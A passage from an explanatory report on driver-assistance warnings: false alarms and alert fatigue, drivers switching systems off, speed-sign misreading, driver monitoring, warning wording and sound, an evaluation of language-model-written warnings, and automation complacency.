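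These proportions are only suggestive because the sample was so small, and the researchers had told drivers to look up. Still, if the drivers had habituated to the sound, looking up should have been among the first responses to weaken. Instead, they did less of the preparation that took more effort, much as Breznitz's participants stopped paying for protection they no longer expected to need.

### Why some experiments find little loss

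Several studies report that drivers tolerate false alarms well. Weibull and colleagues cite two studies of collision warnings in which drivers' behaviour changed little as long as most warnings were true. In one of them, drivers aged 18 to 24 changed their behaviour only when more than 60% of the warnings were false, and drivers over 60 did not change theirs even then. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) mentions simulator studies by Maltz and Shinar and by Schwarz and Fastenmeier in which compliance was similar at different false-alarm rates.

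Song and Wolfe's own results are at the other extreme. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds and pressed a key to show whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Every clip contained a hazard, and in most of the cued trials three short beeps began between half a second before the hazard started to develop and a tenth of a second after. Drivers responded faster with the beeps at every timing, by about 0.4 seconds when the beeps came earliest, and accuracy stayed above 90%.

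In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard, and some of the beeps were false. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group of drivers and half of the time for the other. They did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately. In Song and Wolfe's Bayesian analysis, the data were about 12 times more likely if the beeps had no effect on speed than if they had one. For accuracy, the ratio was about 19.

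They suggest that drivers may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session. Simulator studies that found more tolerance used eight or fewer, while drivers in their own study heard at least 20. But one false alert was enough to slow the drivers in Weibull and colleagues' follow-up, so a fixed limit between 8 and 20 can't be the whole explanation. The share of false alarms doesn't explain the result either. After 80 true warnings and 20 false ones, Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next warning is true at 0.79, and a driver who trusted the warnings that much should have used them.

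Song and Wolfe also suggest that drivers may have habituated to the beeps, since each driver heard 100 sets of them. However, the beeps still affected drivers' responses. When a clip had no hazard, drivers were quicker to say so if the beeps sounded.

A simpler explanation is that the beeps gave drivers little help in the second experiment. In the first experiment a hazard was certain, so a beep could prompt drivers to answer early. In the second, they had to decide whether there was a hazard at all, and they were already right about 93% of the time. No group had perfectly accurate beeps with hazards in half of the clips, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of making hazards less certain. Lees and Lee's result for distracted drivers also fits this explanation, because their warnings helped most when drivers were looking elsewhere.

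Studies also differ in which changes in response they count as harmful. A driver who does not brake for a needless alarm may have judged the situation correctly. Kass, in *Unnecessary alarms*, describes alarms that were correct according to the algorithm but drew little or no response from drivers. A slower response can also be sensible if the driver uses the time to check. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that student pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but performed better on a simultaneous tracking task. Experiments need to measure late responses to real dangers, because that is where the harm lies. Averages can also hide opposite habits. In laboratory work described by Weibull and colleagues, most people adjusted their response rate to the alarm's reliability,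 but some responded to every alarm and one person responded to none.

Warnings came far more often in all of these experiments than they would on a real road. Lees and Lee's drivers received 17 warnings in about 16 miles, which is more than 100 per 100 miles and roughly 100 times the rate in the Michigan field test. Warnings this close together should exaggerate habituation. The experiments also contain far more real danger than a road does, which should keep drivers' belief in the warnings unrealistically high. Lees and Lee's unreliable systems were right 29% of the time, whereas only about 3% of the Michigan warnings pointed to a possible impending crash. A driver on the road who judged warnings by that standard would have far more reason to disbelieve them than anyone in the simulator.

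Annoyance is the hardest of the three to study in a simulator. Lees and Lee warn that although unnecessary alarms supported trust for 27 minutes, drivers may come to resent them over a longer period. A driver may understand why a tone sounds each time the car ahead turns off the road and still find it annoying after a year of commuting.

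## Do drivers ignore or switch off warnings on real roads?

Drivers can often turn warnings off in their own cars, which they usually can't do in a simulator. Researchers have measured how many drivers turn them off by checking the settings in people's cars and by asking drivers. The two methods give very different figures, partly because they measure different things.

### Settings found in cars

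The most detailed observations come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports which systems observers found switched on when customers brought their cars in for service at ten dealerships around Washington, DC, from August to October 2023. The sample was 2,384 cars from six manufacturers, all of model years 2017 to 2023. The study covered only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car.

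Lane departure systems were on in 87% of the cars, and automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of the 293 cars whose drivers could change that setting. Of 1,214 cars with a speed warning, 70% had at least the visual version on, usually a speed-limit symbol that flashes or turns red. But of the 763 cars that also had an audible speed warning, only 14% had it on.

Some of the 86% of drivers whose warning sound was off may not have turned it off themselves. According to the owner's manual, the 2017 Mazda CX-5 left the factory with its speed warning off, so many Mazda owners may never have heard it. Volvos and Mazdas made up 744 of the 763 cars, and the sound was on in 15% of the Volvos and 2% of the Mazdas. It was on in 16 of the 19 Hyundais and Kias. Nineteen cars are too few to say much about those brands, but the overall 14% clearly depends on which brands the observers saw.

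When IIHS made similar observations in 2016, only 51% of lane systems were on. Mazda and Volvo, whose drivers nearly all leave the system on, made up about 60% of the newer sample, which explains some of the rise since then. But use also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo drivers, which Cox and colleagues attribute to changes in design. Almost all of the newer systems can steer the car back into its lane as well as warn, and most of the manufacturers now use a vibrating steering wheel instead of a sound. In about half of the cars, drivers also have to turn the system off through a settings menu rather than with a button. After allowing for make, age and other factors, cars with the menu were 15% more likely to have the system on, so some drivers who would turn it off with a button probably leave it on when they have to search a menu.

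### What drivers say they do

Surveys give higher figures. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* reports a poll of 1,561 UK car owners that the consumer organisation commissioned in January 2025. In it, 54% said that they turned off at least one of five assistance systems at least some of the time. (The organisation's magazine gives the sample as 1,584.)

Truck drivers in Germany gave similar answers about lane keeping but mostly different answers about other systems. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a survey of more than 500 truck drivers by the German Road Safety Council. It found that 59% did not use their assistance systems continuously, and nearly one in five often switched them off. Lane keeping was by far the system most often switched off, at 56%. Only 8% turned off the turning assistant,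 which helps drivers avoid cyclists and pedestrians alongside a turning truck.

| System | Off when observed, US cars, 2023 | UK owners who turn it off at least sometimes, 2025 | German truck drivers who turn it off, reported 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departure or lane keeping | 13% | 42% | 56% |
| Speed warning or assistance | 30% visual, 86% audible | 46% | 16% |
| Automatic emergency braking | 7% | 34% | 5% |
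| Attention or drowsiness monitoring | no figure | 32% | no figure |
| Blind spot monitoring | no figure | 30% | no figure |

The columns are not directly comparable. An observer at a dealership sees whether a system is on at one moment, whereas Which? counted anyone who turns a system off at least some of the time. A driver who turns off lane keeping on one narrow road each week counts in the survey, but the observer would probably find the system on. Many newer cars in Britain also turn their systems back on at every start, because manufacturers build them to European rules, so drivers have to switch a system off again on each trip. The American study excluded such systems.

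Drivers' reasons for switching systems off also differed by system. Most of the British drivers who disabled speed assistance said they didn't need it. Half of those who disabled lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. In the German survey, 53% of drivers found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying. That figure combines three complaints, so it doesn't show how many drivers had simply heard too many warnings.

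Drivers can also ignore a warning that is on, which is harder to observe than switching it off. In studies of everyday driving, about half of all forward collision alarms were the unnecessary alarms that Kass describes, but drivers' lack of response to them is only weak evidence of alert fatigue.

### How cars misread speed limits

Speed assistance takes the limit from a map or a camera, and either can be wrong. The map may be out of date, and the camera may read a sign for a parallel road or an unofficial sign on private land. Passingham's *Is technology ruining new cars?*, the magazine article on the Which? survey, gives examples from Thatcham Research, which assesses vehicle risk for British insurers. Some cars read an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50, and some read "3 t", a weight limit of three tonnes, as 30. A car brand that was new to Britain arrived for assessment without software to recognize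 the national speed limit sign, a white disc with a black diagonal stripe and no number.

These errors can cause false alarms or missed warnings. A car that reads "3 t" as 30 on a 60 mph road will give a false alarm to a driver who is well within the limit. One owner told Which? that her car showed 80 in a 30 mph zone, an error that would leave a speeding driver without a warning. Only the false alarm gives the driver an immediate reason to switch the system off, but a missed warning could encourage overreliance in a driver who has stopped looking at signs.

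Thatcham published its own accuracy tests in June 2026. Its engineers drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles on British roads, and Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for each. Thatcham scored the cars by the share of distance with the correct limit on display and by the share of limit changes after which the car showed the correct new limit. The European Union uses the first measure to approve these systems, with a pass mark of 90%.

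| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at changes of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The MG was wrong at a quarter of the speed limit changes and over about 9% of the distance, although the article's headline was that cars failed "25% of the time". The two error rates can differ because a car can correct itself at the next sign. If the limit changed every mile, the MG would miss about 26 changes in 100 miles but show a wrong limit for only about 9 miles, so each error would last around a third of a mile. The error rate at changes is probably closer to what drivers notice, since they pay most attention to the limit when it has just changed.

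Neither score reflects the size of an error. The Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph too high or too low. The BMW was the most accurate car, but its errors were much larger. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that all three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 15 or 100 mph. Software could easily reject these readings. They matter more if the car also uses them to set its cruising speed, because it may then brake or accelerate sharply.

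Yousif Al-Ani, the engineer who leads this work at Thatcham, told Auto Express that such errors are why people turn speed assistance off. However, Thatcham's test measured what the cars displayed and did not track whether owners switched the system off. The Which? respondents who said they did not need the system gave a different reason, and perfect sign recognition would not change their minds.

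Switching off the sound probably leads to more speeding, because audible speed warnings do reduce it. Cox and colleagues cite large Swedish trials from 1999 to 2002 and a 2014 NHTSA study in which an alert sounded at 8 mph over the limit. In the NHTSA study, the time drivers spent more than 8 mph over the limit fell significantly, and the time they spent more than 20 mph over also fell. A 2012 estimate was that widespread use would reduce fatal crashes by about 5%. Most of the American cars had only the visual warning on, which is probably less effective because drivers can easily overlook it.

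### Warnings about attention

Driver monitoring could produce far more warnings than collision systems do, because drivers often look away. For *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2023), Mulhall, Wilson and colleagues lent 20 healthcare workers a car with monitoring equipment for about two weeks and recorded 168.8 hours of commuting. Several of the researchers work for Seeing Machines, which makes such equipment. The researchers counted how often drivers met the definitions of distraction used by Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety star ratings. Single long glances away occurred 0.89 times an hour, and repeated glances back and forth 0.21 times. If a car warned at every one, someone driving an hour a day would get about 33 warnings a month.

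Owners of cars that already monitor drivers report fewer warnings. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners in September 2024. IIHS funded the survey and designed it with Subaru's cooperation. Over the previous 30 days, 28% of the drivers who used the system had received at least ten warnings to keep their eyes on the road, and 3% had received none. 63% had received no drowsiness warnings. But only 1.7% of the owners whom Subaru invited completed the survey, and 69% of respondents were over 60. Older people are less often distracted at the wheel, so a typical driver would probably get more warnings.

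Most respondents understood what the system was for, and 70% could describe it correctly in their own words. They were less sure what should set it off. Of the drivers who had received a distraction warning, 43% said they had not been distracted most or all of the times they were warned. When asked what they had been doing at the time, 52% of those with such experiences mentioned changing lanes and 37% mentioned using the navigation, radio or climate controls. The system gives no warning while the indicator is on, so the warnings during lane changes suggest that many drivers had not signalled. Cox and colleagues conclude that many supposed false alarms were correct. This is plausible, but the survey did not record how long anyone looked away, and some of the warnings were probably false alarms. Among drivers who said they had rarely or never looked away when the warnings came, 31% had been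 shifting in their seat and 13% had been touching their face or head.

Drowsiness warnings were less convincing. Of the drivers who had received one, 81% recalled getting one when they did not feel drowsy, and only 12% recalled getting one when they were about to fall asleep. People may underestimate how tired they are, but a driver who feels wide awake has little reason to believe the next warning.

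Quality also varies a great deal between cars. For *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), testers from the British magazine *What Car?* drove six new models around a 10-mile rural loop while watching the road as steadily as they could. Four cars gave no false warnings, the MG HS gave two and the Leapmotor C10 gave three. In both the MG and the Leapmotor, one of the warnings came because the driver was reading a different warning on the instrument panel. The Leapmotor's rate is equivalent to 30 false warnings per 100 miles, compared with about one collision warning per 100 miles in the Michigan field test. A single lap can't establish a reliable rate, but *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation*, a review by the British transport research company TRL, also notes continuing concern about high rates of false alerts.

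### What drivers lose by switching off

Drivers have good reason to leave some of these systems on, judging by crash records. In studies published between 2015 and 2023 and summarized by Cox and colleagues, cars with both forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had up to 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front. Lane departure warning was associated with 3% to 11% fewer of the crashes it is meant to prevent, and systems that also steer did slightly better. Cox and colleagues give no figure for blind spot detection, but IIHS credits it with reducing crashes too.

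The figure for front crashes is weak evidence of how drivers respond to warnings, because the car can brake even if the driver ignores the alert. Lane departure warning depends entirely on the driver, and its benefit is much smaller. Disuse may explain part of the difference, because the crash studies compare cars with and without the feature and count a car as having it even if the driver has turned it off. If only about half of the systems were on, as IIHS observed in 2016, and a system that is off prevents nothing, then a reduction of 3% to 11% across all equipped cars would mean about 6% to 22% in those with the system on. This assumes that drivers who leave the warning on would otherwise crash as often as those who don't, and they may well be more careful.

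A driver may lose very little by turning off the warning that suggests a rest. The Autopian's *That Annoying Coffee Cup Warning Light On Your Dashboard* describes an IIHS analysis of this warning and reports that the symbol may sometimes be no more than an annoyance.

### Fatigue, a poor system or dislike of correction?

If drivers switched systems off mainly because of fatigue, cars with higher mileage should have more systems off. Cox and colleagues' dealership data show a slight pattern of this kind for lane systems, which were 2% less likely to be on for each additional 10,000 miles on the odometer. Mileage made no significant difference for speed warnings. The data can't establish whether fatigue was the main reason, because each car was observed only once, and a driver who lost patience in the first week looks the same as one who lost patience after three years. In the Subaru survey,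 "too many alerts" was the most common reason drivers gave for turning monitoring off in their personal settings, at 41%. But only 133 people answered that question, and just 4% of drivers with a personal profile had turned monitoring off that way.

There is stronger evidence that drivers respond to a system's quality. Earlier IIHS research found that drivers more often left lane systems on when those systems steered sooner and prevented more drifts. In the dealership study, the share of lane systems switched on ranged from 56% for Kia to 99% for Mazda, and the two brands that relied on sounds for lane warnings had the most systems off. From the driver's point of view, it is reasonable to turn off a system that beeps at harmless moments and rarely helps.

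ETSC points to a lack of training instead. In the German survey, 32% of the truck drivers had received no briefing on their systems and 45% had relied on informal advice from colleagues. But ETSC does not report whether the untrained drivers switched off more, and there is little support for this explanation in the American data. Sellers spend less time explaining these systems to buyers of used cars, yet lane systems were on in 89% of used cars and 87% of cars still with their first owner. Some used-car buyers may never have learned how to turn them off.

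Dislike of being corrected better explains why drivers reject speed warnings than why they reject lane warnings. Steering a car back into its lane interferes more than a warning does, yet 76% of the American cars that could do this had the function on, and only 11% had the warning alone. Few drivers mean to drift out of their lane, but many mean to drive slightly over the limit, so an accurate speed warning tells them something they already know. In another IIHS survey, which Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, but only 30% would accept one at 1 to 2 mph over. Both alerts would be correct, so better sign reading can't close that gap. According to IIHS's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), about half of drivers would accept a system that actively slowed the car.

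The explanations are hard to separate for attention warnings because a driver who often looks away gets more alerts, including correct ones. In the Subaru survey, 67% of the drivers who used monitoring only sometimes or less found the alerts annoying, compared with 41% of those who usually left it on. Cox and colleagues suggest that the few drivers who never use monitoring may be the ones who would benefit most.

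## How do wording, sound and length change the response to a warning?

A driver can leave a warning switched on and believe it, yet still respond late because the message takes too long to read or the sound is hard to interpret. Designers can improve the message and the sound without changing the sensor. But the features that speed up a response often also annoy drivers, who may then turn the system off.

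### How much can a driver take in?

Cristea and Delhomme (2015), in *Factors influencing drivers’ reading and comprehension of on-board traffic messages*, timed 49 drivers in a desktop simulator as they read traffic messages on a phone or tablet. They took about four seconds to read and understand each message, and longer for warnings than for recommendations. Placing a pictogram above the text made reading faster. A car at 60 mph covers about 350 feet in four seconds, which is more than the 284 feet that Jones's quick driver needs to react and stop. Drivers can probably read in several short glances instead of looking away for four seconds at a stretch, but a written sentence still takes too long to read when a collision is imminent.

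Detailed warnings seem to cause fewer problems when drivers hear the detail than when they see it. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of in-vehicle warning information complexity on drivers*, gave 37 drivers in a simulator warnings at four levels of complexity, under lighter and heavier mental load. Visually detailed warnings delayed braking, especially under heavy load and among drivers with low working memory (the ability to hold information in mind for a short time). Detailed warnings were easier to understand, but under heavier load they lowered a measure of heart-rate variability, which the researchers interpret as a sign of tension and annoyance. A simple display with detailed audio worked best and helped almost every type of driver notice the risk sooner. In Weibull and colleagues' study, drivers also responded faster to a spoken emergency-vehicle alert than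 to a written one.

The right amount of visual information also depends on what the driver is doing. *Impacts of information quantity and display formats on driving behaviors* reports that showing four messages instead of three improved driving in rear-end collision scenarios but worsened it in lane changes. That may be because a driver changing lanes already has mirrors and a blind spot to check. Numbers can also be a problem, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Exercise Caution When Incorporating Numeric Values into Visual Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2025), which bases its advice on feedback from drivers in a simulator study.

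### Urgency and annoyance

NHTSA's research found that how urgent a sound seems depends most on its pitch, its harmonics, the length of each pulse, the share of the pulse at full volume and the gap between bursts. In an NHTSA laboratory test, people also rated louder warnings as more noticeable, more urgent and more annoying. The three ratings were highly correlated, so designers can't easily increase urgency without increasing annoyance.

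In NHTSA's road tests, warnings at 65 decibels lost much of their urgency when music was playing or the windows were open. Warnings at 75 decibels kept more of their urgency, although NHTSA tested only four sounds at that level. A volume that suits a quiet car may therefore be too low on a motorway with the windows down.

Wiese and Lee studied cars that announce e-mails as well as warn of collisions. An e-mail alert 0.3 seconds before a collision warning interfered with the driver's response to the warning, but an alert one second before improved it. In the same experiments, highly urgent sounds made drivers release the accelerator sooner but also annoyed them, which increased their workload. In *Alerts for in-vehicle information systems*, Marshall, Lee and Austria (2007) concluded that annoyance may deserve as much attention as urgency, particularly when the situation is not very urgent.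 This would apply to most of the warnings in the field tests, where a crash was rarely imminent.

Drivers' opinions of a warning sound do not reliably predict how they will react to it. In *Optimizing in-vehicle warning sounds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), pleasantness and perceived urgency strongly influenced how effective drivers thought a warning was, but their braking depended on other factors, including whether the car was leaving its lane.

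The choice of word also affects how urgent a warning sounds. Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017) cite several studies in which people found "danger" more urgent than "attention". Baldwin and May (2005), in *Verbal Collision Avoidance Messages of Varying Perceived Urgency Reduce Crashes*, varied both word and volume in high-risk driving scenarios and got the best results from moderate urgency, either a loud "notice" or a quiet "danger". Combining the most urgent word with the highest volume may therefore make a warning less effective.

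### One alarm or several

A car with several warning functions can give each its own sound or use one sound for all. Separate sounds carry more information, but the driver has to remember what each one means. With a shared alarm, the driver only has to look around for the danger.

In *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007) tested 40 drivers aged 18 to 40 in a simulator, who also had to do sums on an in-car screen. Half heard the same four-pulse tone for every danger. The other half heard different sounds for a frontal collision, a lane drift and a vehicle approaching fast from behind. The lane-drift sound imitated a rumble strip and came from the side the car was drifting towards.

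The separate sounds gave no measurable advantage. Drivers reacted after 1.079 seconds with the shared alarm and 1.078 seconds with separate ones, and both groups responded correctly 72% of the time. Given the standard errors, the true difference could be up to about 0.14 seconds either way, in which time a car at 60 mph travels 12 feet. Even the directional rumble did not help, perhaps because drivers could see the drift as soon as any sound made them look up.

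Reliability made a much larger difference. Each driver did one drive in which three-quarters of the alarms were true and another in which a quarter were. Correct responses fell from 86% in the reliable drive to 58% in the unreliable one. Drivers also braked or steered sharply after 39% of the false alarms in the unreliable drive, compared with 2% in the reliable one. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Cummings and colleagues suggest that drivers preferred to be safe because needless braking had no penalty, but that was true in both drives. The simulator failed to classify 13% of the responses in the reliable drive, compared with 1% in the other, so the size of the drop in correct responses is uncertain.

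These drivers heard 32 warnings in about eight miles, so they had little chance to forget what the sounds meant. In an ordinary car, months may pass between two warnings of the same kind. Such long gaps would probably favour a shared alarm, though the experiment did not test this. Drivers who switch between cars face a similar difficulty. NHTSA has studied whether familiarity with one car's collision warning makes drivers respond worse to another's.

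### Commands and notices

A message can tell the driver what is ahead or what to do about it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1997) describes a simulator experiment that compared the two. The 32 drivers, half under 30 and half over 64, each did 16 drives of about six minutes. When roadworks closed a lane, for example, the message was either "Merge left" or "Lane closed for construction", and it was either spoken or written.

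In the study, compliance was 64.8% with commands and 53.2% with notices, based on how fully the driver carried out the appropriate action over the course of the event. Whether the message was spoken or written made no significant difference.

Commands also had drawbacks. Drivers controlled their speed less steadily with commands than with notices, and rated their own driving lower, at 72 out of 100 compared with 77. They crashed 8.0 times an hour with commands and 6.5 times with notices, but this difference was not statistically significant. Information overload is an unlikely cause, since the commands were shorter. The researchers concluded that drivers paid attention to the message instead of the road, and recommended using commands only in situations that need an immediate response.

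Road signs seemed to offset much of the danger. When signs repeated the messages' information, drivers crashed 3.4 times an hour, compared with 8.5 when most of the information came only from the car. Compliance was almost the same in both cases. The report's tables imply different overall crash rates, so the difference between the two conditions is more reliable than the exact figures.

In the follow-up, the Federal Highway Administration's *Advanced Traveler Information Systems and Commercial Vehicle Operations Components* (1998), 24 people drove a 30-mile route on real roads around Seattle while an experimenter in the back seat triggered the messages. This time all the commands were spoken and all the notices were written. Drivers signalled to change lanes within ten seconds after 87% of commands such as "Change lanes. Stopped vehicle in lane ahead", but after 44% of the equivalent notices.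 Because wording and format changed together, their effects can't be separated, though the simulator results suggest that wording accounts for at least part of the gap.

When the speed limit changed, drivers slowed down after 90% of the commands and 56% of the notices. Much of this slowing was unnecessary. In 77% of the cases with a command, the driver was already at or below the new limit, and in about 87% of those cases the driver slowed down anyway. Drivers who were already at or below the new limit when they received a notice slowed down about 46% of the time. A driver can compare a notice such as "Speed Limit 40 mph" with the speedometer, but most of the commands said only "Slow down" and gave no speed to check.

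The experimenter also noticed that drivers tended to change lanes abruptly on command without carefully checking that it was safe. The experimenter did not count how often this happened, but the observation shows how a command could lead to overreliance, especially if it came from an AI assistant that can be wrong.

The Seattle study also tested whether drivers could cope with one, two or three short messages a minute. More messages did not significantly affect how steadily they drove or how soon they accepted the next one. But 10 of the 21 drivers who answered the question said the system gave them too much information. Some of the extra messages were about kayak rentals and a shoe sale, and measures of steering and speed would not detect any irritation these caused.

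### Warnings written by a language model

Inoshita's design instructs a language model to make suggestions rather than give commands, and to match the urgency of the message to the risk. The tired driver who is on the phone while changing lanes in a traffic jam has a risk score, *R*, of 0.72, which counts as high. But because *R* is a weighted sum, a single extreme danger may not raise it to the high-risk threshold of 0.6. A weary driver who is dozing off while going straight ahead in smooth traffic scores 0.59, so the system would class the risk as medium. Uncertainty in the classifier also lowers the score. If it were only 80% confident of each label for the driver on the phone, *R* would fall to 0.58 and that risk would also count as medium.

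Inoshita rates each message on five qualities, each from 0 to 1, and averages them with equal weight.

| Quality | How Inoshita calculates it |
|---|---|
| Tone | 1 minus the difference between *R* and the tone (gentle 0, warning 0.5, urgent 1) |
| Relevance | A language model's rating from 1 to 5, rescaled |
| Conciseness | 1 for up to 8 words, falling evenly to 0 at 15 words |
| Information load | 1 minus a third for each number, name or pointing word such as "there" |
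| Acceptability | 40% from fixed rules about wording, 60% from a language model's ratings |

For the driver on the phone, a message in a warning tone scores 1 − |0.5 − 0.72| = 0.78 for tone, while an urgent one scores 1 − |1 − 0.72| = 0.72. The milder message scores higher even though the system rates the risk as high. An urgent tone scores higher only when *R* is above 0.75, and the highest *R* possible with the labels is 0.825, so this would happen in very few situations.

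The acceptability score starts at 0.5. The rules deduct 0.3 for an opening command and 0.2 for words such as "immediately", and add 0.2 for phrases such as "would you". "Pull over immediately" therefore scores zero, whatever the danger. This conflicts with the Federal Highway Administration's advice to use commands in emergencies, but fits its advice for less urgent moments. A penalty that shrank as *R* rose would fit both. Inoshita lists scoring that accounts for risk as an open question.

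Long messages would also be impractical in an emergency. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, eight words take 3.2 seconds, which is all the time Jones's quick driver has to avoid a stationary object at 60 mph. Spoken sentences are better suited to warnings about drowsiness or phone use, where the danger usually builds more slowly.

### Do better scores mean better warnings?

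Inoshita tested the system on 213 driving clips. Five language models wrote messages from the correct labels for each clip, and Inoshita compared these messages with fixed templates chosen at random from three per risk level. In another version, the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, received only the driver's emotion.

| Source of message | Total | Relevance | Conciseness | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
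| Fixed templates | 0.795 | 0.669 | 1.000 | 0.598 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.790 | 0.673 | 0.977 | 0.623 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.774 | 0.730 | 0.949 | 0.507 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, emotion only | 0.774 | 0.711 | 0.994 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.763 | 0.590 | 0.822 | 0.725 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.685 | 0.545 | 0.700 | 0.501 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.653 | 0.516 | 0.323 | 0.768 |

The fixed templates had the highest total. Inoshita attributes this to their short sentences and argues that language models have the advantage in relevance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% higher than the templates on relevance, but that is only about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. Gemma was barely ahead of the templates, and the other three models were behind them. All five models are now old or small, so newer ones might do better. GPT-5-mini's total was low partly because its messages were 12 to 14 words long, which was within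 the 15-word limit but lost most of the points for conciseness.

Inoshita also tested the score on deliberately bad messages. Selected good messages averaged 0.821, while commands averaged 0.541 and irrelevant sentences 0.677. The bad messages all scored lower than the good ones, as expected, but irrelevant sentences scored higher than both commands and GPT-5-mini's real messages. Relevance makes up only a fifth of the total, so a short, polite sentence can score well even if it has nothing to do with the situation.

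Only 13 of the 213 clips were high risk, so the averages mostly describe messages for moments when little was wrong. The system wrote a message for every clip, and the scoring cannot give credit for sending no message. Of the 609 clips in the full test set, 383 were low risk. A car that issued a message in every such situation would soon cause alert fatigue, however well the messages were worded.

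GPT-5 rated the messages for tone and relevance, and its ratings made up most of the acceptability score. Its input for the relevance rating included the labels and the risk level but not the video. Inoshita had two other language models repeat the relevance and acceptability ratings for one set of messages, and the three models ranked the messages fairly consistently. This suggests that the ratings are repeatable, but it does not show that drivers would agree with them. Inoshita calls tests with people the highest priority for future work.

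### When the camera misreads the driver

A message about the driver's mood or behaviour depends on labels that may be wrong. Inoshita's recognition model averaged 82.7% accuracy across the four kinds of label. If its errors were independent, all four labels would be right at once less than half the time.

Inoshita replaced one correct label at a time with a random wrong one to find out which errors matter most. The language models also output the tone and risk level of each message they generated, and Inoshita counted how often both stayed the same.

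| Model | Wrong emotion | Wrong behaviour | Wrong manoeuvre | Wrong traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54% | 82% | 79% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 79% | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48% | 84% | 78% | 88% |

A wrong emotion label changed the outcome most often for every model, though for Qwen2.5-7B a wrong behaviour label changed it almost as often. Inoshita recommends giving emotion recognition the largest share of computing power. But emotion also has the largest weight in the risk formula, so an error there tends to change *R* more. Inoshita replies that equal weights left the total message score almost unchanged. This does not settle the matter, because removing other parts of the system also barely changed the score, and the test with equal weights did not involve wrong labels.

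The tone labels that models give their messages are also a poor guide to what a driver would hear. Qwen2.5-7B's labels matched GPT-5's judgement 70% of the time, slightly worse than chance given how many messages were gentle. Some of the changes in the table may therefore be only in the label, which the driver never sees.

Even so, a system that misreads a driver's emotion can give the wrong message. In Inoshita's example, the system mistakes a tired driver for an angry one and suggests calming down instead of resting. A simple tone would have left the driver free to work out the cause, whereas this message points to the wrong one. A driver who knows they are not angry then has good reason to take the next message less seriously.

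## Why do drivers rely too much on assistance that usually works?

Frequent false alarms teach drivers to doubt a system, but when it is nearly always right, they learn that checking it is a waste of effort, which is true on almost every trip. Psychologists call the resulting loss of monitoring automation complacency. This complacency is probably the main way overtrust turns into overreliance, and drivers can easily miss it in themselves because nothing goes wrong until the system fails.

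### From success to surprise

Suppose a driver has a new car with Level 2 assistance. At first she watches it closely. For several weeks it keeps to its lane and slows down for traffic, so she trusts it more and looks at the navigation screen for longer, which leaves her less aware of what is around her. She also forgets the limits listed in the manual, or never learns them, because she has not seen the car reach one. One night the car does not detect a stopped vehicle in her lane. She has a few seconds to notice the vehicle, realize that her own car is not slowing down, and brake or steer.

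Studies of real driving link both the use of assistance systems and experience with them to more distraction. AARP's *4 Reasons It Might Be Dangerous to Rely on Your Car's Technology* describes work by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and Virginia Tech, in which experienced users were more likely than new users to do distracting things while the systems were on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites further studies in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Drivers using Level 2 assistance handled phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, than when they drove manually. Part of that difference could arise because drivers switch the assistance on in easier conditions, such as on a quiet motorway, where looking away is less risky.

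Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained complacency in terms of attention. They found that it appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not remove it. On this account, overreliance comes from how drivers divide their limited attention, not simply from laziness. They shift attention away from a system that never seems to need it, which would be sensible if the rare failures did little harm.

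Driving without seeing a mistake is also weaker evidence of a system's reliability than it seems. Guy Mangiamele, whose firm AMCI Testing evaluates car technology, says in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's system may go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. If a system makes serious mistakes at random, averaging one per 1,000 miles, the chance of driving *m* miles without one is *e*^(−*m*/1000), which is 97% for a 30-mile trip and 61% for 500 miles. Most drivers would therefore see no serious mistake in their first 500 miles, even though the system is far too unreliable to leave unsupervised.

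Real failures also cluster in particular situations, which makes the system's record even less informative. A driver who has followed moving traffic for two years has learned almost nothing about how the car will respond when it approaches a stationary vehicle at 75 mph.

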